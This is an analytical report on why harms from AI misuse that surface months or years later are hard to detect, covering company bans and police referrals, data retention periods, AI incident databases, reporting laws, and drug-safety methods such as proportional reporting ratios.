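OpenAI's automated systems check all conversations for signs of harmful activity. Trained staff then read the flagged ones in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and decide whether to dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or ban the user. After a ban, the company tries to close the user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that most bans involve only the company and the user, who can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

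Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes similar steps, along with an attempt to identify who is behind the activity where the evidence allows. Some investigations begin with a tip from outside the company. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), about a group in Cambodia that ran investment and romance scams, the first lead came from WhatsApp.

Without a tip, reviewers read a conversation only if an automated system flags it. The warehouse worker's programming lessons would probably not have triggered a flag, so no reviewer would have read them. When a conversation is flagged, reviewers decide soon afterward, using what they can see at that point. OpenAI's description doesn't mention anyone returning to a closed case to check how it turned out.

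### What the companies count

Companies mostly publish the number of accounts or groups they have stopped. OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had banned more accounts than that, but analysed only those with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques.

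The number of accounts a company bans depends on how hard it looks for misuse as well as on how much misuse there is. If Anthropic doubled its investigators and found twice as many accounts misusing its models, the number of offenders might not have changed. The published case studies are also not a random sample, since Anthropic picks the most notable and novel ones.

Some of the cases do include damage, particularly those in which the AI carried out part of the attack. Anthropic found that AI directly executed or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report. At one software company, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In such an attack, the assistance and the damage occur in the same session, so the AI company's records can contain both.

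When someone learns from a chatbot and later acts without it, the usage records contain the conversation but not the outcome. This biases the records towards quick harms. Incident databases have the same bias, but for a different reason.

OpenAI has also begun to count its referrals to police. It made more than 200 over possible violence in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how many users and conversations they came from. Without the last figure, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a referral rate.

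Investigators also request data from AI companies. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. It received 146 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. These requests may be the most likely way for a company to learn of harm that surfaces years later, because an investigator can ask about an old conversation. However, the totals do not separate requests about old conversations from those about recent ones, and a request can succeed only if the conversation still exists.

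### What happens after a ban

In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the people involved, which it says shut down the whole operation. The bans may have ended the use of Claude without ending the projects. The group in Yemen had already built simulation software that runs offline without Claude. Anthropic has no evidence that the group has fielded a working weapon. If the group fields one in 2029, the ban will not have prevented it, and Anthropic's records may contain nothing about it.

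A ban stops further assistance, but it also stops the company from observing the user. Anthropic has described the later conduct of only a few users, some of whom came back. In May 2026, it investigated a platform that gave researchers access to Claude in countries where the model is not available. Anthropic's safeguards blocked one request about experiments that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and government authorities.

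The platform's operator returned to Claude within days. Over the following weeks, Anthropic saw that the virus research was continuing and that the operator was sending sensitive biology questions to another company's model. Anthropic could see this only because the operator had come back. If the operator had moved entirely to the competitor, Anthropic's records might have ended in May, as if the project had stopped.

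People who return after a ban may differ from those who don't. For example, they still need help, while someone who has already learned enough has no reason to come back. So even if a company carefully followed every returning user, it would learn little about the people most likely to cause harm without more help.

An AI company's own records also don't cover what its users do with other companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different points in their work. In one of Anthropic's cases, a China-based user ran a private model alongside Claude while building software for attacks on air defences, and no AI company receives a record of what such a model produces.

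Investigators can sometimes look beyond their own platform. In a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user had described to ChatGPT tactics aimed at dissidents and critics of China, and investigators searched public sources and found online activity consistent with those tactics. This method works for campaigns that leave public traces, but it would not have helped with the program hidden in the warehouse worker's ordering system.

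Even a complete follow-up would sometimes not show whether a case was misuse. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It compares the problem to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments that could help prepare for a pandemic or start one. The plan was at a very early stage, so any damage from it, deliberate or accidental, would probably be years away.

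### How long the records last

A company can only review the records it has kept. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out the retention periods for its consumer products. When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a conversation as breaking its usage rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores, which rate whether the conversation is harmful, for up to seven.

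According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the same limits for flagged conversations apply to business customers. Otherwise, Anthropic deletes within 30 days what these customers send and receive through its API, which connects Claude to their own software. Under agreements with some customers, it normally keeps nothing.

Since 9 June 2026, those customers have had to accept 30 days of retention to use the strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Espionage and data extortion campaigns, for example, may consist of steps that look ordinary one at a time. In one such case, described in Anthropic's September report, a Russia-based user obtained restricted goods through intermediaries. The individual requests were for price quotes, tender documents and lists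 of suppliers.

A thirty-day retention period is long enough to connect requests within a campaign that lasts a few weeks, but not within a plan that develops over a year, unless an early request triggers a flag that extends the period.

OpenAI connects separate conversations differently. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can take into account later. In OpenAI's own tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases about harming others. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and violence, but not yet biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time" but does not specify how long.

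The European Union's AI Act sets record-keeping rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must be kept for at least six months. Technical documents must remain available for ten years after a system goes on the market, according to the text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. These documents describe the system and do not record what it told a particular user. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) points out that the Act does not treat general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as high-risk.

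The table applies these periods to three latencies. Eight months is the time between the ban and the attack in the Tumbler Ridge case, three years is the mean latency in the worked example, and ten years stands for a very slow harm.

| Record | Retention period | Left after 8 months? | After 3 years? | After 10 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: conversation the user deletes, not flagged | Up to 30 days | No | No | No |
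| Anthropic: business use through the programming interface, not flagged | Usually 30 days or less | No | No | No |
| Anthropic: conversation the user never deletes | No fixed limit | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
| Anthropic: copy for training without the user's identity, if the user allows it | Up to 5 years | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Anthropic: text of a flagged conversation | Up to 2 years | Possibly | No | No |
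| Anthropic: scores of a flagged conversation | Up to 7 years | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| EU: logs of a high-risk system | At least 6 months | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| EU: technical documents of a high-risk system | 10 years from market release | Normally | Normally | Not guaranteed |

Most of Anthropic's retention periods are maximums, so the company may delete a record sooner. It can also keep conversations longer to comply with the law, resolve disputes or combat misuse. The last row is marked "not guaranteed" for ten years because its period starts when the system goes on sale. If someone uses the system a year after its release and causes damage ten years later, the damage occurs eleven years after that period began.

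After three years, all that remains of a flagged conversation might be its scores. These could show that an automated system had classified it as dangerous, but not what the user had asked or what help Claude had given. An unflagged conversation remains readable only if the user hasn't deleted it. An offender with something to hide is more likely to have deleted it than the warehouse worker, who had no harmful purpose when he took his lessons.

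If latency is exponential with a mean of three years, as in the worked example, about 3% of harms happen within 30 days of the assistance, 49% within two years and 90% within seven. The investigation also takes up part of the retention period. If finding the cause of the damage takes five months, as in the invented case, the text of a flagged conversation could still exist for at most 41% of harms. These shares depend entirely on the assumed latency and apply only to assistance that the automated systems flagged.

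Keeping every conversation for ten years would remove most of these gaps, but it would also create a vast store of private conversations that thieves, governments and the company itself could misuse.

### The test of imminent danger

Even if a company still has a conversation on record, it has to decide whether to report it. In June 2025, OpenAI required signs of "credible and imminent planning" before it would refer a case to the police. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes a similar test, in which a human reviewer judges whether someone is an imminent threat to others.

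A test for imminent threats excludes slow plans by design, even when a user's intention is clear. The user may become an imminent threat later, but by then the company may have banned them or they may have stopped using the chatbot.

There are still good reasons for the test. Police can act on a tip about an attack planned for Saturday, but they have fewer options when a person has committed no crime and may commit one someday. The company must also justify handing over private writing, which is easier when somebody is in immediate danger.

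According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not referring the Tumbler Ridge account, and would have broken no US law if the events had happened there. The company set its own threshold for referrals and has changed its policy in several steps.

OpenAI adopted more flexible referral criteria some months before February 2026. In her letter to the Canadian government that month, O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use to flag violence. The policy OpenAI published in April kept the words "imminent and credible".

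On 30 October, OpenAI announced measures that do not involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Although a pause is only temporary, it does not require anyone to predict when an attack will happen, so OpenAI can use it even when a slow plan does not meet the referral test.

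Anthropic has also referred users to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbots, counted two referrals within six weeks and found no published threshold for either.

Lowering the threshold for reporting conversations to police would catch more slow plans, but Geist objects that it would also expose more innocent people to investigation and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He adds that the same standard would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle almost everything people write. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reported that many users already disliked the current practice when OpenAI disclosed it.

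A hypothetical example shows why there would be many false alarms. Suppose ten of every million users will seriously injure someone in the next few years. A very good review process identifies nine of them and wrongly selects only one in a thousand of the other users. It would refer about 1,009 people per million users, about 1,000 of them wrongly. Real reviewers might be more or less accurate, but they face the same problem whenever future attackers are rare.

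Delay makes mistaken referrals harder to count. Police can soon suspect a false alarm if they receive a tip about an attack planned for next week and nothing happens, but a year without incident proves little when the tip concerns a vague plan, because the person may still act in the second or third year. A company that lowered its referral threshold in 2026 might not know for years how many of its new referrals were mistaken. Police intervention adds to the difficulty because it may prevent the act that would have shown a referral was right.

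OpenAI cites as a success its referral of a Brazilian farmer who allegedly discussed plans with ChatGPT over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him in August 2026 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied only his side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo takes these details from a news report that OpenAI linked to. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but no one can tell from the absence of an attack whether the father would have carried one out.

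O'Leary wrote after the attack that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025. Whether a lower referral threshold is worthwhile depends partly on how many users had similar conversations and never harmed anyone, a number no company has published. OpenAI is in the best position to identify those users, but finding out what they did later would mean following people who are mostly innocent.

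Geist would first have companies disclose their standards for alerting the police and publish yearly totals of what they report. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. A user OpenAI banned in December will have had only weeks or months to cause harm by the time the report appears.

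## Incident databases and legally required reports

A company that bans a user seldom learns what that person did next. Incident records start from the harm, so they can in principle include AI assistance however long ago it was given. But the more time has passed, the less likely anyone is to connect the harm to the assistance.

### How news becomes an entry

The two best-known public databases both rely mainly on news reports. Members of the public send articles to the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit stories they happened to read, although some also search for incidents. Human editors decide whether a story describes a distinct incident. If it does, they give the incident a number and collect later articles about it under that number.

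The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). A news service supplies AIM with clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Automation makes AIM much larger than the AI Incident Database. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, AIM held 14,530 incidents and hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. By mid-November, the OECD listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards.

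Duplicate entries explain part of the difference. AIM processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event that appear further apart may produce separate entries. The Florida State University shooting of April 2025 has at least three entries. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Aided Florida State University Shooter* (2026), dated 6 April, covers the victims' families' plans to sue. OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting*, dated 3 May, mentions an investigation of OpenAI. OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026), dated 11 May, covers a lawsuit. Anyone who only counts entries will find three cases in the spring of 2026 and may not notice that all three concern one shooting from the year before.

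The three AI-generated descriptions also present ChatGPT's role with different degrees of certainty. In the April entry, the gunman "possibly" received advice from ChatGPT. The 3 May entry presents the advice as fact and the use of ChatGPT as a direct cause of deaths and injuries. The 11 May entry describes ChatGPT's role as an allegation again. These changes may only reflect the wording of the latest articles, so a researcher has to read the articles to judge how strong the evidence is.

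Human editors avoid many of these duplicates, but their interests affect what the AI Incident Database contains. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reviewed the 148 entries added to the database from May to July 2026. As its editor, he had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press, which led to at least 15 entries. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. The same caution applies to old chatbot cases, which he was also working through that spring.

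### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel with six filters:

- **Detection:** the harm occurs and someone can detect it.
- **Attribution:** someone recognises the AI's part in it.
- **Recording:** someone creates a record of the harm, and the record survives.
- **Disclosure:** the record reaches somebody who reports it.
- **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
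- **Scope:** the case fits the database's definition of an incident.

The Pirkkala stabbing passed the first four filters within a day because the attacker sent a newspaper a manifesto that mentioned ChatGPT. The hypothetical warehouse worker's sabotage was much less likely to pass the filters, only partly because of latency.

Latency made little difference to detection, because the program would have been just as well hidden if the worker had learned to write it the week before. Latency matters most for attribution. An investigator who finds a recent chatbot conversation about deleting database entries will see the connection at once, but may not look back far enough to find beginner's lessons from two years ago, or may not see the connection if they do.

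Recording also becomes harder with time, since the worker or the company may have deleted the conversations by the time the harm surfaces. A prosecutor has less reason to disclose old lessons in court than recent questions about the crime. The age of the assistance doesn't directly affect capture, which depends on whether a contributor or news service picks up the story.

A database's definition of an incident can also exclude delayed harms, though less obviously. The AI Incident Database requires an alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system is "implicated". AIM's definition includes systems that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". Under either definition, an editor could reasonably decide that general programming lessons given two years before the sabotage are too remote to count, although the same lessons given the day before might qualify.

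The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose a short-latency case has a 70% chance of passing each of the six filters, and so about a 12% chance of passing them all. If long latency halves the chance of passing the attribution, recording and scope filters, the overall chance falls to about 1.5%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a database could contain eight short-latency cases for every long-latency one even if equal numbers of both had already caused damage.

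Mengesha and colleagues consider slow, diffuse harms unlikely to be included in incident databases, such as those from a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises people from certain postcodes. A delayed attack, by contrast, can cause sudden, widely reported damage, but it may still be missing from the databases because nobody knows that AI was involved. Governments may also withhold details of terrorism cases for security reasons, which Mengesha and colleagues give as an example of friction at the disclosure stage.

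Even after a case enters a database, researchers may not find it. The AI Incident Database uses software to sort entries into standard risk categories. The software correctly placed the Pirkkala stabbing under malicious use, but chose the subcategory "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and marked the intent as "unintentional". A researcher who searched these labels for deliberate violence would miss the case.

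### Delays in real entries

The Pirkkala entry dates from 13 May 2026, 358 days after the attack. Almost all of the delay came at the capture stage, because the information was public from the first day but nobody had written an entry.

On the same day, the database added an attempted stabbing at a police station in Tira, Israel, on 5 March 2025. *Incident 1490* (AI Incident Database, 2026) says prosecutors alleged that the 16-year-old suspect had consulted ChatGPT about possible attacks, but public reports do not establish what it answered. The allegation became public 77 days after the attack, and the entry followed 357 days after that. Since the two cases have consecutive numbers and the same creation date, the editor was probably working through old cases of violence.

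The Zürich-Oerlikon attack took even longer to be recorded. On 9 September 2026, a week before the trial and 708 days after the attack, *Kinderhort-Attacke in Zürich* (Graf, 2026) reported the alleged use of ChatGPT. The case is entry 1691 in the AI Incident Database. Atherton's list of entries up to the end of July stops at 1618, so the database must have added the case after that. If Graf's article was the first public mention of ChatGPT in the case, the recording delay was at least 708 days.

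| Attack | AI link public | Database entry | Days from attack to entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zürich-Oerlikon, 1 October 2024 | By 9 September 2026 | AI Incident Database, after July 2026 | Probably at least 708 |
| Tira, 5 March 2025 | 21 May 2025 | AI Incident Database, 13 May 2026 | 434 |
| Florida State University, 17 April 2025 | By 6 April 2026 | AIM, dated 6 April, 3 May and 11 May 2026 | 354, 381 and 389 |
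| Pirkkala, 20 May 2025 | 20 May 2025 | AI Incident Database, 13 May 2026 | 358 |

In the Zürich case, the recording delay was probably much longer than the latency. Graf reports that the attacker planned the attack over several weeks, so the assistance and the attack were probably close together. The case entered the database about two years after the attack, and an analyst who saw only that delay might mistake it for an example of slow harm.

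Atherton's list gives a rough idea of how common such delays are. Of the first 122 entries in the batch, 119 have an incident date, and the table groups those 119 by date.

| Date of the incident | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2026, the months in which the database added them | 41 | 34% |
| January to April 2026 | 31 | 26% |
| 2 May to December 2025 | 27 | 23% |
| 1 May 2025 or earlier | 20 | 17% |

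At least one in six entries was therefore a year or more late. The oldest, a scam that used a deepfake of the British financial journalist Martin Lewis, has an incident date of 1 January 2020. Another, a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition, entered the database nearly five years later.

The delays differ by type of harm. Six of the ten dated entries that Atherton groups under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks were at least a year late, compared with three of the 24 dated entries on scams and impersonation. Viewers can tell from a fake video itself that it was made with AI, while a chatbot's part in planning an attack usually comes out through an investigation or a lawsuit. This could explain the difference, but so could the editor's decision to catch up on old chatbot cases in those months, and ten entries are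 too few to tell which.

The sample is also right-truncated for recording delay, so an attack from 2025 whose AI link emerges in 2028 would be missing.

### Event dates and news dates

A trend can look quite different depending on whether an analyst dates attacks by when they happened or by when news reports revealed the AI link. Suppose ten AI-assisted attacks happen every year from 2023 to 2026, and each one's AI link becomes public exactly one year later. If the analyst uses the news date, the count is zero in 2023 and ten in each later year, which wrongly suggests that AI-assisted attacks began in 2024. If the analyst uses the event date, a database downloaded at the end of 2026 shows ten attacks in each of the first three years and none in 2026, which wrongly suggests that the attacks stopped.

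The AI Incident Database uses event dates, so its figures for past years keep growing. The 119 dated entries include 37 incidents from 2025, none of which were in the database at the end of April 2026. Anyone comparing 2025 with 2024 in April would therefore have had a lower figure for 2025 than in August. AIM dates the Florida entries by news coverage, which avoids these gaps in recent months but assigns a 2025 shooting to 2026.

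Counting entries by the date they were added creates a different problem. The database added 101 entries from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), and 108 in the following three months, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of February 2026. Judging by the entry numbers, it added another 109 from February to April 2026. The latest batch has 148, a rise of more than a third in one quarter, but only about a third of its dated entries describe events from that quarter. The rise could reflect more harm, more reporting or an editor adding entries faster.

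The OECD notes on AIM's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. Using a share corrects for the growing interest in AI, but AI news also includes product launches and stock prices. If companies released twice as many products, the share could fall without any reduction in harm.

### Comparing harm with use

Exposure is a better denominator. Mengesha and colleagues begin by writing a monitoring question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The general form is "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

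In their self-harm example, the subjects are US users' conversations with chatbots, the opportunity is a request for support, the risk event is a harmful response, and the timeframe is a calendar year. They then estimate exposure and harm for two consecutive years and sort the result into one of four categories:

- *Escalating:* harm per unit of exposure is rising, and exposure is rising or flat.
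- *Mitigating:* exposure is rising, but harm per unit of exposure is falling or flat.
- *Concentrating:* exposure is falling, but harm per unit of exposure is rising or flat.
- *Receding:* harm per unit of exposure is falling, and exposure is falling or flat.

If the evidence is too weak to establish the trends, the answer is "unclassifiable".

Relying on the databases alone would have been very misleading. AIM had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories about chatbot behaviour, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from two to 12, but the estimated number of harms in them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase in estimated harms comes from two entries, one about a statement by OpenAI on users who show signs of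 suicidal thinking and the other about harmful chatbot characters across several platforms.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore used the databases only as a lower bound and built their main estimates from company figures and surveys. In those estimates, harm grew more slowly than exposure, which puts the case under "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they gave that category a probability of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

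The method suits this question partly because the risk event happens inside the conversation. A chatbot's bad answer in 2025 comes from a conversation in 2025, so harm and exposure always fall in the same year. If the risk event were a suicide attempt, the harm could come after the conversation, and harm from misuse can come much later still.

Comparing harm and use from the same year can then give the wrong category. Suppose every million risky conversations lead to ten harms, always one year later. There are 2 million such conversations in 2023, 4 million in 2024, 12 million in 2025 and 15 million in 2026.

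| Year | Conversations | Harms, from the previous year's conversations | Harms per million conversations in the same year | Apparent change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 20 | 5 | |
| 2025 | 12 million | 40 | 3.3 | Mitigating |
| 2026 | 15 million | 120 | 8 | Escalating |

The real rate is ten harms per million conversations throughout. Rapid growth in use makes the chatbots appear to be getting safer in 2025, and a government might credit a new safeguard. In 2026, they appear to be getting much more dangerous because growth slows while harms from earlier conversations continue to surface.

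An analyst could fix the problem by asking a question with two dates, such as how many of the 2024 conversations in which users asked how to break into a computer network had led to damage by the end of 2029. The framework allows analysts to choose a timeframe that suits the harm. But to answer such a question, investigators must date the assistance behind each harm, and neither database has a standard field for that date. In the Florida entries, for instance, the OECD gives no date for the gunman's first or last relevant conversation.

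### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps because a company may have information that never appears in the news. But as of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues described the existing reporting duties as narrow and fragmented across jurisdictions.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents |
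| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |

A provider supplies an AI system or model, while a deployer uses one in its own work. Reports under Article 73 go to national authorities, and reports under Article 55 go to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the two sets. The American laws do not require public disclosure either, so these reports may help officials without giving outside researchers better data.

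The thresholds exclude most cases in the public databases. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the EU's definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that "any common-sense reading would consider serious". The American laws set a much higher bar of catastrophic harm, so a school stabbing with three survivors would fall far below it, however much a chatbot helped.

Since August 2023, China has also required companies that offer generative AI to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems, according to Wei and Heim (2025), *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Mengesha and colleagues do not count China among the jurisdictions that require AI incident reports, perhaps because the rule concerns what a chatbot produces more than the harm that follows.

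European law also requires companies to monitor their products after release. Article 72 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and Measure 3.5 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Both call for companies to collect and analyse internal and external data, but neither specifies a method of analysis. Each company therefore has to decide whether to compare this year's harm with this year's use or with use in earlier years.

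### Would harm after three years be reported?

Suppose the warehouse worker's program deletes the orders three years after his lessons. His employer, the victim, has no duty to report an AI incident, and neither do the police or the prosecutor, because none of them provided or deployed the chatbot. Article 73 would not apply to an ordinary chatbot, since the EU does not class such products as high-risk.

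Any duty to report in Europe would therefore fall on the chatbot's provider under Article 55, but only if its model counted as a systemic risk. The lost orders would also have to qualify as a serious incident, which an official might doubt. In California and New York, the case would be far too small to require a report.

A much larger harm could meet the American thresholds. Suppose a group releases a nerve agent in 2029 after learning part of the method from a frontier model in 2026. The developer would be responsible for reporting it. It would hear about the attack from the news, but it would still have to connect the attackers with an old account and find out what they had learned from its model. Under Anthropic's retention periods, for example, the text of a flagged conversation would be deleted within two years.

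When a reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, a report is not late just because the harm surfaced three years after the AI assistance. Wei and Heim describe phased reporting, in which a company reports an incident shortly after discovering it and adds the results of its investigation later, and they cite Article 73 as an example.

It is hard to decide which discovery should start the reporting deadline. A company might learn of an attack on Monday, find the attacker's account on Thursday and conclude a month later that its model had helped. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI found the shooter's second account soon after police released her name. When the assistance came years before the attack, these steps could be years apart. A deadline that starts with the attack would often expire before anyone knew about the AI, while one that starts when the company concludes that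 its model helped would never begin if the company did not investigate.

### Reporting rules in other industries

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and found that vague thresholds help companies avoid reporting. When US rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, they denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the same fault investigators had identified. An AI company could similarly dispute whether an answer its model gave three years earlier contributed to an attack, and the long interval would make its argument more plausible.

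Some US states exempted companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data were encrypted, even when the thieves also took the key. Wei and Heim cite a study in which states that ended this exemption had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The study also found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. These harms can produce complaints fairly quickly, so the results may not apply to harms that surface years after the AI assistance.

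Rules designed to hold companies accountable can also discourage them from looking for incidents. Aviation addresses this with a separate, voluntary system for learning from safety problems. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and regulators generally cannot use the reports to punish the people who file them. The system has received over two million reports since 1975. A similar scheme for US railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would readily join such a scheme, because they compete strongly and already share little.

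Who submits reports may matter most for detecting delayed harm. A study of aircraft collisions with wildlife estimated that 91% were reported to official systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. With AI, the developer may have the conversation, the police may have the suspect's computer, and a company's technician may understand the damage. A law that requires reports only from the developer relies on the party least likely to see damage that appears later.

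Wei and Heim also recommend collecting near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, so near misses provide far more material to learn from. A foiled plot fits this definition, but dangerous assistance that has not yet led to harm is harder to classify because it still could. For example, OpenAI could have filed the account it banned in June 2025 as a near miss, and the entry would have looked correct for eight months.

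## Drug safety: how late effects of medicines are found

Medicines can also cause harm years after people take them, and drug regulators have been searching for such harm for decades. Their work is easier than studying AI misuse because pharmacies usually record the medicine and patients have little reason to hide that they took it. Even so, American doctors gave one hormone to pregnant women for more than 20 years before anybody noticed that it caused cancer in some of their daughters.

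Trials before approval often miss effects that are rare or slow to appear, so a new drug's safety becomes clear only after several years on the market, as Ribeiro-Vaz, Silva and colleagues (2016) explain in *How to promote adverse drug reaction reports using information systems*. Much of the later search for these effects relies on reports from doctors and patients.

### Voluntary reports and the reporting ratio

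Doctors and pharmacists who suspect that a medicine has made someone ill can report it to the authorities without proof, and in many countries patients can too. The World Health Organization pools reports from 150 countries, according to *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024).

Analysts search these reports for a *signal*, information suggesting a possible new link between a product and a harm that deserves investigation. One common tool is the *proportional reporting ratio*, which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) presented in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the same share for other drugs. The numbers in this example are invented.

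| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

Proportional reporting ratio = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)) = (20/200) / (1,000/100,000) = 10% / 1% = 10

Analysts often count a result as a signal if the ratio is above 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. The European Medicines Agency has built the ratio into its data system and regularly uses the ratio to screen new reports.

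The reports don't show how many people took the drug, and AI incident databases lack the same kind of exposure data. The ratio gets around this by comparing reports with other reports, but it then depends on what people choose to report. A ratio of 10 therefore doesn't mean that the new drug makes liver injury ten times as likely.

Most signals also turn out to be known reactions or remain unresolved. In British reports from 1996 to 1998, Evans and colleagues found 481 signals, of which 70% were known reactions and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness. That left 17% to investigate. Loke and colleagues checked 56 new signals published between 2017 and 2021 and found that no later study had confirmed any of them by June 2023. A study of one of these signals, a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage, had found no association between the drugs and bad birth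 outcomes.

### Why late effects produce few reports

Somebody has to suspect a medicine before they can report a reaction to it. If a patient gets a rash two days after starting a new tablet, she and her doctor will probably suspect the tablet. If she develops cancer 15 years after stopping it, she may have a new doctor who has never seen the prescription. Karimi, Star and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Duration of Treatment on Reported Time-to-Onset*, note that people are less likely to report reactions that occur after treatment has ended.

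Doctors do not report most of the reactions they detect. Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 10% reached the authorities. If a drug causes 40 cancers and 10% are reported, the authorities receive four reports, one more than the minimum of three. If doctors are a tenth as likely to report a late cancer as a quick reaction, the expected number falls to 0.4, and there will probably be no report.

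Frequent reports of a quick reaction can also hide a slow one. Suppose all four cancer reports arrive, but the drug often causes nausea and has 4,000 reports in total. Cancer then makes up 0.1% of its reports. If the share for other drugs is also 0.1%, the ratio is 1 and there is no signal, even though the drug caused all four cancers.

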